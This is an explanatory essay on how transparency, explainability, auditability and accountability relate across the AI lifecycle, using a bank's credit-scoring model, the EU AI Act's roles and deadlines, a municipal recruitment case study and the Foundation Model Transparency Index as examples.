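# Transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability across the AI lifecycle

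## What do the four terms mean, and what is an AI lifecycle?

Transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability are four requirements that lawmakers, standards bodies and writers of ethics guidelines place on artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the organisations behind them. The terms refer to different kinds of thing, though people sometimes use them interchangeably. Transparency means that information is available to some audience. Explainability is the capacity to give a person an understandable account of how a system works or how it reached an output. Auditability is the set of conditions that allow an independent party to check a system against a standard. Accountability is a relation in which one party must answer to another for its conduct. An AI lifecycle is the series of stages a system passes through, from the first plan to shutdown. The records that matter and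 the people who hold them change from stage to stage.

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software vendor. The model uses data about a loan applicant, such as income and past repayments, to produce a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank refuses an applicant with a low score, and she complains and wants to know what went wrong. The bank's complaints staff did not build the model, and the vendor does not know who she is.

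### Transparency and explainability

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, covers both terms in one of its AI principles, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. Under this principle, transparency begins with disclosing that AI is in use, so the applicant would learn that a model had a part in the decision. It also includes information about how people developed, trained and deployed the system. It generally doesn't include source code or proprietary datasets, because these may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

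*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), a book chapter on AI audits, defines transparency more simply, as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making processes and context of use. This definition leaves out the audience, which matters a good deal. If the vendor gives the bank two hundred pages of technical documentation under a confidentiality agreement, the model becomes fairly transparent to the bank but stays as opaque as before to the applicant. A claim that a system is transparent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which information is available and to whom. The information also has to cover the organisations as well as the software. The bank, for example, chose the score below which it refuses loans, and no document about the model would contain that choice.

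The OECD uses explainability to mean that people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about. It suggests that an explanation could include the main factors in a decision, the decisive factor, the data or logic behind the specific result, or the reason a similar-looking case turned out differently. The applicant might be told, for example, that a neighbour with the same income got the loan because he had less debt. A file of the model's numerical weights would be more complete, but it would not help her understand the decision.

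The OECD cautions that a developer who has to make a system explainable may need to reduce its variables to a set small enough for people to follow, which can reduce accuracy in complicated problems. It also warns that explanations can create privacy and security problems, and that the expense falls harder on small firms. The principle includes no figures on the loss of accuracy, which has to be measured for each system.

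An explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong. A bank employee could give the applicant a clear, plausible reason that had no bearing on her score. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the output, and faithfulness is much harder to check than clarity.

Not everyone distinguishes transparency from explainability in the same way. *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the European Union's AI Act, quotes a recital of the Act in which explainability is part of transparency.

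### Auditability

In an audit, someone independent gathers evidence about a system and compares it with a standard. Auditability is what has to be in place beforehand. Verma and colleagues define it as the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. They add that a system can have this capacity whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. Their conditions include documentation, traceable data, and access to logs and model attributes.

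Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether the bank's model treats men and women alike. The auditor needs records of scores, decisions and later repayments, and permission to see them. The auditor also needs a testable criterion, such as a maximum gap in approval rates between men and women with similar repayment histories. "The model shall be fair" is too vague to test. The auditor can measure a gap without knowing how the model computes a score, but knowing this would help the auditor find the cause.

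*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides the records into records *from* a system and records *about* it. Records from the system describe how it ran, which for the applicant would be a log entry with her input data, her score, the time and the model version. Records about the system describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and would include the vendor's description of its training data and the bank's memo on the cut-off. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back through both kinds of record to the data, model version, settings and human decisions that produced it. If the log entry lacks the version number, no one can trace her score to a particular version of the model, however good the vendor's paperwork is.

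Verma and colleagues also write that auditability "ensures" that the people involved can be held accountable. This seems too strong, because good records and open access do not oblige anyone to carry out an audit or act on its findings.

### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents entered the results in the Domesday Books. Today citizens expect the authorities to account to them. Mark Bovens recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and complains that, in political talk, the word had come to stand for openness, fairness, responsiveness and good government generally, until it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Used that way, it is a term of praise, and nobody can establish whether an organisation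 is accountable because people disagree about what good conduct is.

Bovens, a professor of public administration who was writing about EU institutions, proposed a narrower meaning. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum is the person or body to whom it owes the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The relationship normally unfolds in this order:

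1. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, with data on what it did, how, and with what result. After a failure it also has to offer explanations and justifications.
2. The forum questions the actor. It can challenge the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct.
3. The forum passes judgement. It may approve the annual accounts, denounce a policy or publicly condemn an official.
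4. Consequences may follow for the actor.

Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences is essential, even if nobody ever imposes them, because it separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. The word would also suggest that forums exist only to find fault, when they often approve of what they see and sometimes reward it. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to answer questions in front of television cameras.

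The consequences need not come from the forum. An audit office, for example, may expose waste but have no power to stop it. Parliament can then put pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. Bovens counts this as accountability, which is sensible because most real arrangements would otherwise not meet his definition.

Bovens regards freedom of information and open government as important prerequisites of accountability, but not as accountability itself, because they do not guarantee that a specific forum will scrutinise the information released. Consultation is not accountability either, because people who comment on a plan in advance are contributing to a decision, whereas an account concerns past conduct.

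Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind, not software vendors. Chappidi and colleagues, like several other researchers on algorithms, extend his model by looking at where the obligation to give an account comes from. A law, a regulator's policy or an organisation's own code can specify the actor, the activities it must account for and the forum that receives the account. This extension seems sound because the definition does not require the actor to hold public office. But one has to look for the obligation in each case, since a company does not owe the public an account simply because it is powerful.

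The bank has several such relations. It is accountable to its regulators and, if the applicant sues, to a court. The vendor is accountable to the bank as far as their contract requires. The applicant is a weak forum because she can ask questions and form a judgement but can do little to the bank unless an ombudsman, a regulator or a judge takes up her case. The model is not an actor in any of these relations. It has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose, so "accountable AI" can only be shorthand for people and organisations who answer for a system.

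### The stages of a lifecycle

Most descriptions of the AI lifecycle put events in the same order but divide them into stages differently. A full sequence has seven stages: planning, data collection, development, evaluation, release, use and retirement. The OECD's report on managing risk, *Advancing accountability in AI*, has a shorter sequence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a longer one in its diagram *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*.

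| Stage | OECD report | FDA diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning and design | Planning and design |
| Data collection | Data collection and processing | Data collection and management |
| Development | Model building and validation | Model building and tuning |
| Evaluation | Part of model building and validation | Verification and validation |
| Release | Deployment | Model deployment |
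| Use | Operation and monitoring | Operations and monitoring; real-world performance evaluation |
| Retirement | None | None |

Two international standards, ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology and ISO/IEC 5338 on lifecycle processes, also deal with the subject.

The FDA's extra phases reflect a concern with evidence. Verification is separate from building the model, and another phase after release compares performance in the field with a baseline. The agency also lists considerations under each phase, which show that some of the groundwork for an audit has to begin early. Data versioning and traceability are listed under data collection. Interpretability and explainability are listed under planning, long before the model produces any output to explain. Logging and auditing are listed under operations.

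Both lists end with a system that is still running, so neither covers retirement. This matters because the refused applicant could complain months after the decision, when the bank has moved to a newer model and the vendor has deleted the old one. Whether anyone can then reconstruct her score depends on what the bank and the vendor kept. The AI Act also has no definition of an ordinary, planned retirement, though it does define withdrawal, which keeps a system from reaching the market, and recall, which includes taking a system out of service.

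The stages can also repeat and overlap. The OECD report describes risk management as iterative, with findings from one stage used in others. For example, a vendor that retrains its model on last year's loans returns to data collection while the bank keeps using the earlier version.

### Roles, risk classes and dates in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. So the vendor is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is neither. If the bank had commissioned the model and put it into service under its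 own name, it would also be the provider.

The duties increase with risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly carry disclosure duties, and the many remaining systems pose minimal or no risk. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many agents.

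An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, as listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it has a sensitive use. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu groups these uses under eight headings, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

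The vendor's model clearly falls under point 5(b). Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The bank might argue that a score merely prepares a decision by its loan officers, but that argument would probably fail. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, states on its page *High-risk AI systems* that the exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, and that profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's economic situation.

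Whether a system is high-risk under point 5(b) depends, though, on whether it assesses creditworthiness itself. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a credit agency that passes its scores to a third party, which then decides on the loan. The agency's system is high-risk even though the agency does not make that decision. By contrast, a tool that handles complaints after a loan decision falls outside point 5(b) as long as it does not itself assess creditworthiness. The applicant could therefore be refused with the help of a high-risk system and then have her complaint handled by one that is not high-risk under that point.

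High-risk duties include risk management, quality criteria for data, technical documentation and logging. None of them applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, put them back by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The lawmakers' stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Some papers from 2026 still give August 2026 as the start of these duties, which is the superseded date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the current sequence:

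| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure duties under Article 50; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition for marking synthetic content |
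| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, credit scoring among them |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Even after the 2027 date, the Act will not cover every credit model. Under the European Union's amended text, a high-risk system already on the market before the duties start comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market, so the vendor could sell an unchanged model to another bank in 2028 without new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The recital on this grace period contains no test of what makes a design change significant, so a vendor that retrains its model every year on new repayment data cannot tell from the recital whether retraining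 would bring the model under the Act.

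## How do the main frameworks connect the four?

The main frameworks all treat transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability as connected, but they disagree about which depend on which. Some of this disagreement is only about how to classify the terms, but the rest has practical consequences. For example, a regulator who takes a clear explanation as a sign that a bank keeps good records may be misled if a system can be explainable without being auditable.

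### What the headings imply

In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the list. One requirement, transparency, consists of traceability, explainability and communication. Another, accountability, covers auditability, risk management and ways of assigning responsibility for failures.

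This grouping defines explainability as part of transparency, so explaining a system always involves some transparency about it. The link between auditability and accountability, by contrast, is a claim about how things work in practice. According to the passage of the guidelines that Verma and colleagues quote, auditability "plays a key role" in accountability, especially in critical applications. This could mean that accountability requires auditability, or only that auditability helps.

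The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organized the concepts differently in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It lists "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and "explainable and interpretable" as another. In NIST's view, accountability presupposes transparency. The framework treats explainability as separate from transparency, so a company could in principle do well on one and badly on the other. It does not list auditability as a separate characteristic.

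Frameworks differ in where they place traceability. The EU group put it under transparency and put auditability under accountability, even though an auditor of the bank's credit model needs traceability. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, puts both under accountability, next to "answerability", its term for an unbroken chain of people who answer for an outcome. Neither arrangement is wrong, but they aren't evidence that one property produces another.

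### Does an audit need an explanation?

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues put the requirements in an order. They build responsible AI out of regulation, trustworthy technology, auditability together with accountability, and governance. Before release, an auditor checks the system against general AI law, the rules of its sector and its own specification, and this stage ends with certification. They call auditability "required, yet not sufficient" for responsible use. After release, accountability takes the form of continuous monitoring. If monitoring uncovers a problem, the developers analyse the incident, reduce the risk and submit the redesigned system to a new audit.

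The claim about sufficiency seems right, but the division into auditability before release and accountability after it is too neat. The bank may ask the vendor to justify its training data before buying anything, which is accountability before release. An auditor may want to examine two years of loan decisions, which is only possible after release. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' definition of a responsible system requires both properties during design, development and use, so the division is best read as a difference in emphasis. Monitoring also differs from accountability in Bovens's sense, because a bank could watch its model closely for years without owing anybody an account of what it found.

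They also describe explanations as vital to auditability, though elsewhere they write only that auditability "may require" transparency. Verma and colleagues write that transparency and explainability both contribute a great deal to an effective audit, but they do not treat either as a condition of auditability. They count the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing. These statements are compatible if explanations improve audits but are not required for them.

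An example that Verma and colleagues cite supports this reading. The US news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and reported racial bias. The journalists did not have the vendor's formula, so they compared people's scores with their later criminal records.

Whether an audit needs an explanation depends on the standard. An auditor can check a limit on the gap in approvals between men and women by counting approvals. But if the standard forbids the credit model to use postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, the auditor would need to know what drives the scores, either from an explanation or from experiments on the model.

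### Traceability as a bridge

Some researchers have looked for a concept that connects information to accountability, rather than producing another list. In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) proposes traceability, which he defines broadly. Tracing a system means establishing how it worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll compared versions of the principle in AI policy documents from around the world, derived software requirements from them, and matched those requirements with existing tools. He found gaps between what traceability requires and what the tools can do.

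Including purpose is important. The credit model's logs could show that it gave the applicant a low score because of two missed payments, but not why the bank wanted an automated score or who decided that missed payments from six years ago should still count. A forum needs to know about those choices to judge the bank's conduct. On Kroll's account of traceability, transparency serves accountability when the information connects what a machine did to what people decided. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises time, aiming to reconstruct what lay behind a system's behaviour at a given moment.

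Reconstruction of this kind is hard if the labels in the records are unreliable. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, distinguishes two ways of referring to software. A nominal reference is a label, such as "version 3", that people maintain by convention, so the software can change while the label stays the same. A content-addressed reference is a code computed from the software's content, so any change in the content produces a different code.

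Azarang started from a real release process that had an evaluation suite and a gate to stop releases that failed it. In all fourteen records of evaluation evidence, the field identifying the evaluated system was empty. The only other identifier was the same for two different releases. The process had authorised a release on evidence that nobody could link to the released system, and none of its checks had detected the problem. The team fixed the fault within a week of its discovery.

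Azarang then surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms on which companies build, test, release or run software, including 27 for serving models and agents. An agent's behaviour depends on the model version, its instructions, the tools it can call and its retrieval and runtime settings, and any of these can change while the source code stays the same. No platform recorded a content-addressed identity for that whole combination by default, although 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms offered version numbers by default. The survey relied on documentation, so it could have missed undocumented features. A content-addressed identity for the source code is enough for a simple system whose model version is fixed, whose instructions are in the source code, whose tools never change and which retrieves nothing while running. The bank's scoring model is probably closer to that case than an agent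 is.

Azarang also distinguishes traceability from justifiability, which matters for accountability. Traceability concerns how things are related, such as which test belongs to which release. Justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at the time warranted the release, and only this question can be answered "no". Perfect traces could prove that a vendor released a model after it had failed its tests, but someone would still have to examine them and object.

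### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a different way to connect the four, taken from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A judge reviewing such a decision asks whether the process was proper, and generally not whether the outcome was right. The judge checks whether the authority considered all the relevant information, ignored the irrelevant, and made the decision itself rather than handing it to somebody else. English law contains no general duty to give reasons, but courts have still reviewed life-and-death decisions in this way.

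Reviewability applies the same approach to automated decisions in any sector. A decision process is reviewable if the organisations involved keep the technical and organisational records that someone would need to assess the process as a whole and individual decisions within it. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

1. Commissioning, which includes problem definition, impact assessment and procurement.
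2. Model building, which includes data collection, pre-processing, training and testing.
3. Decision-making, which includes deployment, use and consequences.
4. Investigation, which includes audit and disclosure.

This sequence starts before data collection and continues past the decision to its effects, but it has no step for retirement. For the bank, the records would include the board minutes on why it wanted a scoring model, the contract with the vendor, the applicant's input data, what the loan officer did with her score, and any later inquiry. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record only information that is relevant to the account someone owes, accurate and complete, proportionate in its detail, and comprehensible to the forum that will receive it. Too much information can hide what matters, whether or not anyone intends it to. The vendor's two hundred pages of documentation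 might be relevant and accurate, but they would not be comprehensible to the applicant if she were the forum.

They also name "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people responsible for a system do not think to record its organisational side. This opacity does not come from complicated models or trade secrets, and no explanation method can fix it, because the missing facts were never in the model.

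Reviewability greatly reduces the need for explanations, because much of what a court or regulator wants to know lies outside the model. To check whether the bank considered only relevant information, a reviewer can look at the factors the designers selected, the training data, the data entered for the applicant and the outputs that staff relied on, without understanding the model's inner workings. The argument is weaker for proxies, which Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge as a particular problem. A postcode may look harmless but still carry information about ethnicity. A reviewer who reads only the list of inputs could miss this. To detect it, they would need to test outcomes across groups or find out what the model had learned, so reviewability does not make explainability redundant.

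Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of auditability. This is reasonable, since both depend on documentation and access to logs. But an audit compares a system with a fixed standard, whereas the records of a reviewable process should also serve a court, a complaints office or the bank's own managers, who may have questions that nobody anticipated.

Keeping such records also has side effects. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found tensions between internal and external demands on records, and resistance from employees to practices their organisations had imposed. People who know that a record will be used to judge them may change what they do or what they write down, so keeping more records does not necessarily produce a more accurate account.

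### Transparency as the ability to settle questions

Cobbe and colleagues require information to suit its forum, but they do not say how to establish that it does. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) offer a method in *Transparency as Answerability*. They treat transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as a job candidate, a recruiter or an appeals assessor. Each role has legitimate questions, which follow from its rights, duties and practical responsibilities. A system is transparent to a role if someone in that role has enough access to settle those questions.

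The definition depends on a map of how information moves. The map has "sites", such as a CV or a score, which hold information, and "channels", which turn information at some sites into information at others. Information flows through the map in one direction. A coarse map might show only candidates going in and a ranked list coming out, while a finer one would divide this process into filtering, interviewing and scoring.

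A question is a choice between alternative maps. For example, "Does the tool use the CV in scoring?" has two alternatives, one with a path from the CV to the score and one without. A system's structure settles a question if it fits exactly one alternative, and partly settles it if it rules out some alternatives but leaves others open. A question can also rest on a false assumption. "How much weight did my CV get?" has no answer if the tool never reads CVs.

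A role's access includes knowledge of the system's structure, from documentation or training, and access to the actual values in a case, from logs or a screen. For example, a recruiter needs the manual to know what a score means, and the log or screen to see what the score was.

Brännström and colleagues add a cautious rule for partial access. Suppose a recruiter can see six component scores and a total, but an undisclosed step can also affect the total. The recruiter cannot conclude that the six scores produced the total. They may have been bypassed, so they count as side effects in an explanation of the total.

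This account covers whether a true answer exists in the system and whether a person in the given role can reach it. It deliberately leaves out whether that person would understand the answer, so it is a precondition of explainability in the sense used here, not a substitute for it. An explanation method can produce fluent text even when the system has no information on the point in question, but that text will be at best an approximation.

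### The municipal recruitment case

Brännström and colleagues tried the method on a municipality that was considering a commercial AI recruitment tool. They held more than ten hours of one-to-one interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and provider representatives, and examined documents from both organisations. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so the researchers could map the human process and the software separately before combining them.

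In the existing process for senior jobs, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored applicants on a four-grade scale. They then met to choose a shortlist of applicants, who took a personality test and had an interview. After a reference check, the hiring manager made the final choice. Nobody formally recorded the reasons for the decisions at the selection meeting.

The tool interviewed candidates by chat, scored each answer separately with fixed rules or language models, and then produced a ranked list. For a minority of candidates, outsourced human evaluators scored the answers instead. The output did not indicate which candidates these were, so recruiters could not tell whether a score came from software or a person.

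The difference matters because the software scored each answer independently, whereas a human evaluator took earlier answers into account. Brännström and colleagues imagine a candidate who gives hostile answers to two early questions and competent answers to all the later ones, but gets low scores throughout. An appeals assessor would see that something was wrong. The early hostility might have lowered the later scores if a person had scored the interview, but if software had, there must be another cause. The assessor could not tell which, because the system never showed whether a person or software had done the scoring.

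The candidate would be in an even worse position. The tool separated the interview from the scoring, but after a chat interview the candidate might naturally imagine a single AI interviewer that follows the conversation and forms an impression. The candidate would therefore not know enough about the tool's structure to ask the right questions.

The researchers compared three ways of installing the tool, all using identical software from the provider. In the smallest installation, the tool only collects applications and filters out people who lack mandatory qualifications. In the middle one, its scores replace those of the recruiter and hiring manager, but the selection meeting still takes place. In the largest, there is no meeting, and candidates below a threshold are rejected without any human having assessed them for selection.

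They then graded 24 questions from five roles as answerable, partly answerable or blocked. The smallest installation left the grades as they were. A selection of the grades for the middle one shows that the tool made some questions harder to answer and others easier:

| Role and question | Before the tool | Tool's scores replace human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Partly |
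| HR manager: which steps touch personal data, and is the flow traceable? | Answerable | Blocked |
| HR manager: how did we reach this decision, according to the logs? | Blocked | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: what was the basis of the decision? | Answerable through another role | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: did people follow the procedure, according to the logs? | Blocked | Partly |

Two questions about logs could not be answered even before AI was introduced, because people made decisions in meetings and kept only personal notes and rough scores. The tool helped with these questions, presumably because it left more of a record. But recruiters also lost the knowledge they used to gain from reading and scoring applications themselves. In the largest installation, a recruiter could no longer establish whether a candidate below the threshold met the criteria.

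The two worst defects, the unrecorded meetings and the undisclosed human scoring, each affected several roles. The remedies were fairly simple: the municipality introduced new logging routines, and the provider had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored. These findings are the most persuasive part of the study because a general demand for "more transparency" would not have revealed either defect. Checklists such as the EU expert group's assessment list cover one organisation at a time, usually the developer, and could easily miss an information gap between two organisations.

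The evidence is limited. It comes from one municipality, and Brännström and colleagues assigned the grades themselves. They chose illustrative questions and used people's professional responsibilities as a stand-in for a full analysis of their legal duties. They report no second round of grading after the repairs. The paper discloses that Mattias Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment.

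The definition also does not specify which questions are legitimate. A map of information flows cannot show whether a rejected candidate is entitled to know how rivals scored, so someone has to decide that. Even when a question can be answered, the definition does not require anyone to answer it. Brännström and colleagues point out that a person may have all the necessary information but no authority to act on it, so transparency in their sense can be complete without accountability.

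### Five dimensions of accountability, and no shared measure

The literature on language models has the opposite imbalance, with plenty written about accountability but few ways to tell whether anyone has achieved it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and March 2026. They narrowed 4,512 records to 122 studies and added twelve regulatory and standards documents. They used the results to build an accountability framework, also called LAAF.

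They start from Bovens's actor and forum and divide accountability into five dimensions. Applied to a bank whose loan officers use a language model to draft credit memos, the dimensions ask the following:

| Dimension | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and justification | Can it explain and justify its choice of model, data and prompts? |
| Oversight | Can a loan officer meaningfully review a memo and overrule it? |
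| Organisation and governance | Has it given named people responsibilities and a route for raising problems? |
| Moral and professional duty | Does the loan officer still take responsibility for the decision? |
| Enforcement and redress | Does anyone investigate failures, impose sanctions and compensate people? |

The dimensions reinforce one another, and a bank could satisfy one or two of them and still be unaccountable overall. They describe transparency on its own as "publication without consequence". The list is broader than Bovens's definition. For example, a loan officer who corrects a memo before it leaves the bank controls an output but has not necessarily given an account to anyone. The first and last dimensions are closest to the relation Bovens defined, because the first covers the account and the last, enforcement and redress, covers its consequences. The 122 studies treated enforcement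 and redress least often and gave oversight and disclosure the most attention.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared metrics for any of the five. They examined eight public evaluation resources, including TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model gives true answers, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. All eight concern the system's outputs or its security, and none measures whether human review changes anything or whether an incident leads to lasting correction.

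This gap matters for every framework discussed so far. The claim that more transparency leads to more accountability relates two quantities, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the second. LAAF includes some candidate indicators, such as how often reviewers override the system and what share of incidents an organisation closes. These are a start, but ambiguous. A high override rate could mean that reviewers are attentive or that the model is poor, and an organisation can close an incident without fixing its cause.

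The review's search terms required a language model or a related technology, so it has little bearing on older credit-scoring systems. Chaturvedi and colleagues rated only 28 of the 122 studies as high quality and classed 23 as purely conceptual. They also present LAAF as a synthesis that nobody has yet validated. Still, the lack of metrics seems a fairly safe finding, because a single widely used measure would have been hard to overlook.

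### Three counterexamples

Without measurements, one can still test the logic of the claimed links. One property is sufficient for another if having the first guarantees the second, and necessary if the second is impossible without the first. A single coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes either kind of claim, but it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

Suppose the vendor publishes nothing about its credit model but lets an auditor appointed by the bank's regulator examine the code, training data, logs and repayment records under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor tests the model against a written standard and reports to the regulator, which can question and fine the bank. The system is auditable and the bank is accountable to its regulator, although the public knows nothing about the model. Auditability therefore does not require public transparency, and neither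 does accountability to some forums, such as a regulator.

On the relational definition, the system is transparent to the auditor, who needs information about it to carry out the audit. NIST's view that accountability presupposes transparency therefore holds if it means transparency to the forum concerned, but not if it means publication. The arrangement still does not help the refused applicant, who has to trust an auditor she has never heard of and a report she cannot read.

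Suppose someone releases a language model under a pseudonym, with its weights, code and training data, and then disappears. Anyone can inspect the model and test it against a standard. But if someone finds a flaw in the training data, nobody is there to explain why it was included, and no forum has anyone to question. The model is transparent and largely auditable, but nobody is accountable for creating it. Verma and colleagues' claim that auditability ensures accountability fails here too, because an audit can show that a model is defective without showing who must answer for it.

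A company that then uses the model in its own service would have to answer for that use, and under the EU AI Act it could have duties as a deployer or even a provider. This only partly closes the gap, because the company can justify adopting the model but cannot give the original developer's reasons for its training choices. If those reasons were never written down, then no matter how many files are available to download, the model also lacks traceability in Kroll's sense.

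**A readable scorecard without logs.** Finally, suppose the bank replaces its model with a one-page scorecard. Every applicant starts with 50 points, gains 20 for two years in the same job and loses 15 for each missed payment. The bank refuses anyone below 60. An applicant with a steady job and one missed payment gets 50 + 20 − 15 = 55 points and no loan. The explanation is easy to understand and faithful, since she would have had 70 points without the missed payment. But the bank discards the application data and keeps no record of scores or of exceptions its staff make.

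An auditor could study the scorecard and object to its rules, but could not find out whether staff had applied them, whether they had quietly approved other people with 55 points, or whether women with 55 points had got fewer exceptions than men. Explainability is therefore not sufficient for auditability. The municipality's old hiring process was a real case with much the same defect, since recruiters could state their criteria but the logs did not record how they had reached a decision. The bank could fix the problem without changing any of the scorecard's rules if it stored each applicant's data, the version of the scorecard, the score, the final decision and the reason for any exception.

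## When does disclosure lead to accountability?

Suppose the bank now keeps proper records and publishes a yearly report on its credit scoring, with approval rates for men and women. Many people would expect such a report to make the bank accountable. For that to happen, four events have to follow one another:

1. The bank publishes information that bears on its conduct.
2. Somebody who can make use of the information reads it.
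3. That reader, or somebody the reader alerts, can demand an answer from the bank.
4. Something changes. The bank might alter its cut-off, compensate applicants or pay a fine.

Accountability in Bovens's sense does not require change. A regulator may question the bank, hear a good justification and leave everything as it was. The lack of change is a sign of failure only if the report revealed something that needed changing.

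### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) is an influential critique of the chain from disclosure to accountability. It argues that most calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insights, which create the knowledge people need to govern it. On this view, each disclosed fact brings observers closer to a full understanding. The paper traces this idea to the eighteenth century, when Sweden's 1766 press law gave publishers a right of access to government records and Jeremy Bentham wrote that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave".

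They object that seeing a system doesn't amount to knowing how it works, let alone governing it. Disclosure helps only if the information is understandable and the audience is competent and involved, and publication guarantees neither. They also borrow a distinction between "soft" accountability, in which an organisation must answer for its actions, and "hard" accountability, in which somebody can also impose sanctions and demand compensation. The bank's report might lead only to a newspaper interview, with no sanctions or compensation.

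Ananny and Crawford prefer looking across a system to looking inside it, because a system includes people and institutions as well as code. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) takes further limits of transparency from their article: systems change after people have observed them, and disclosure can disempower the people it makes visible or create false confidence in something too complex to understand.

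This argument is conceptual. It shows that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, which few defenders of transparency would deny, but not how often disclosure fails to lead to accountability or at which step.

### What AI companies publish

The best measurements concern the first link. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, also called general-purpose models, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. Companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, and scores rose by almost ten points on average after this stage.

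The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index has now had three editions:

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public material |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

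The last two rows are not directly comparable, so the 17-point difference between them can't be read as a fall of that size in transparency. Only nine indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, and they made several stricter. The set of companies also changed, and the reports the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those companies wrote themselves.

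Still, seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, and some stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. So some of the decline is real, but it is unclear how much.

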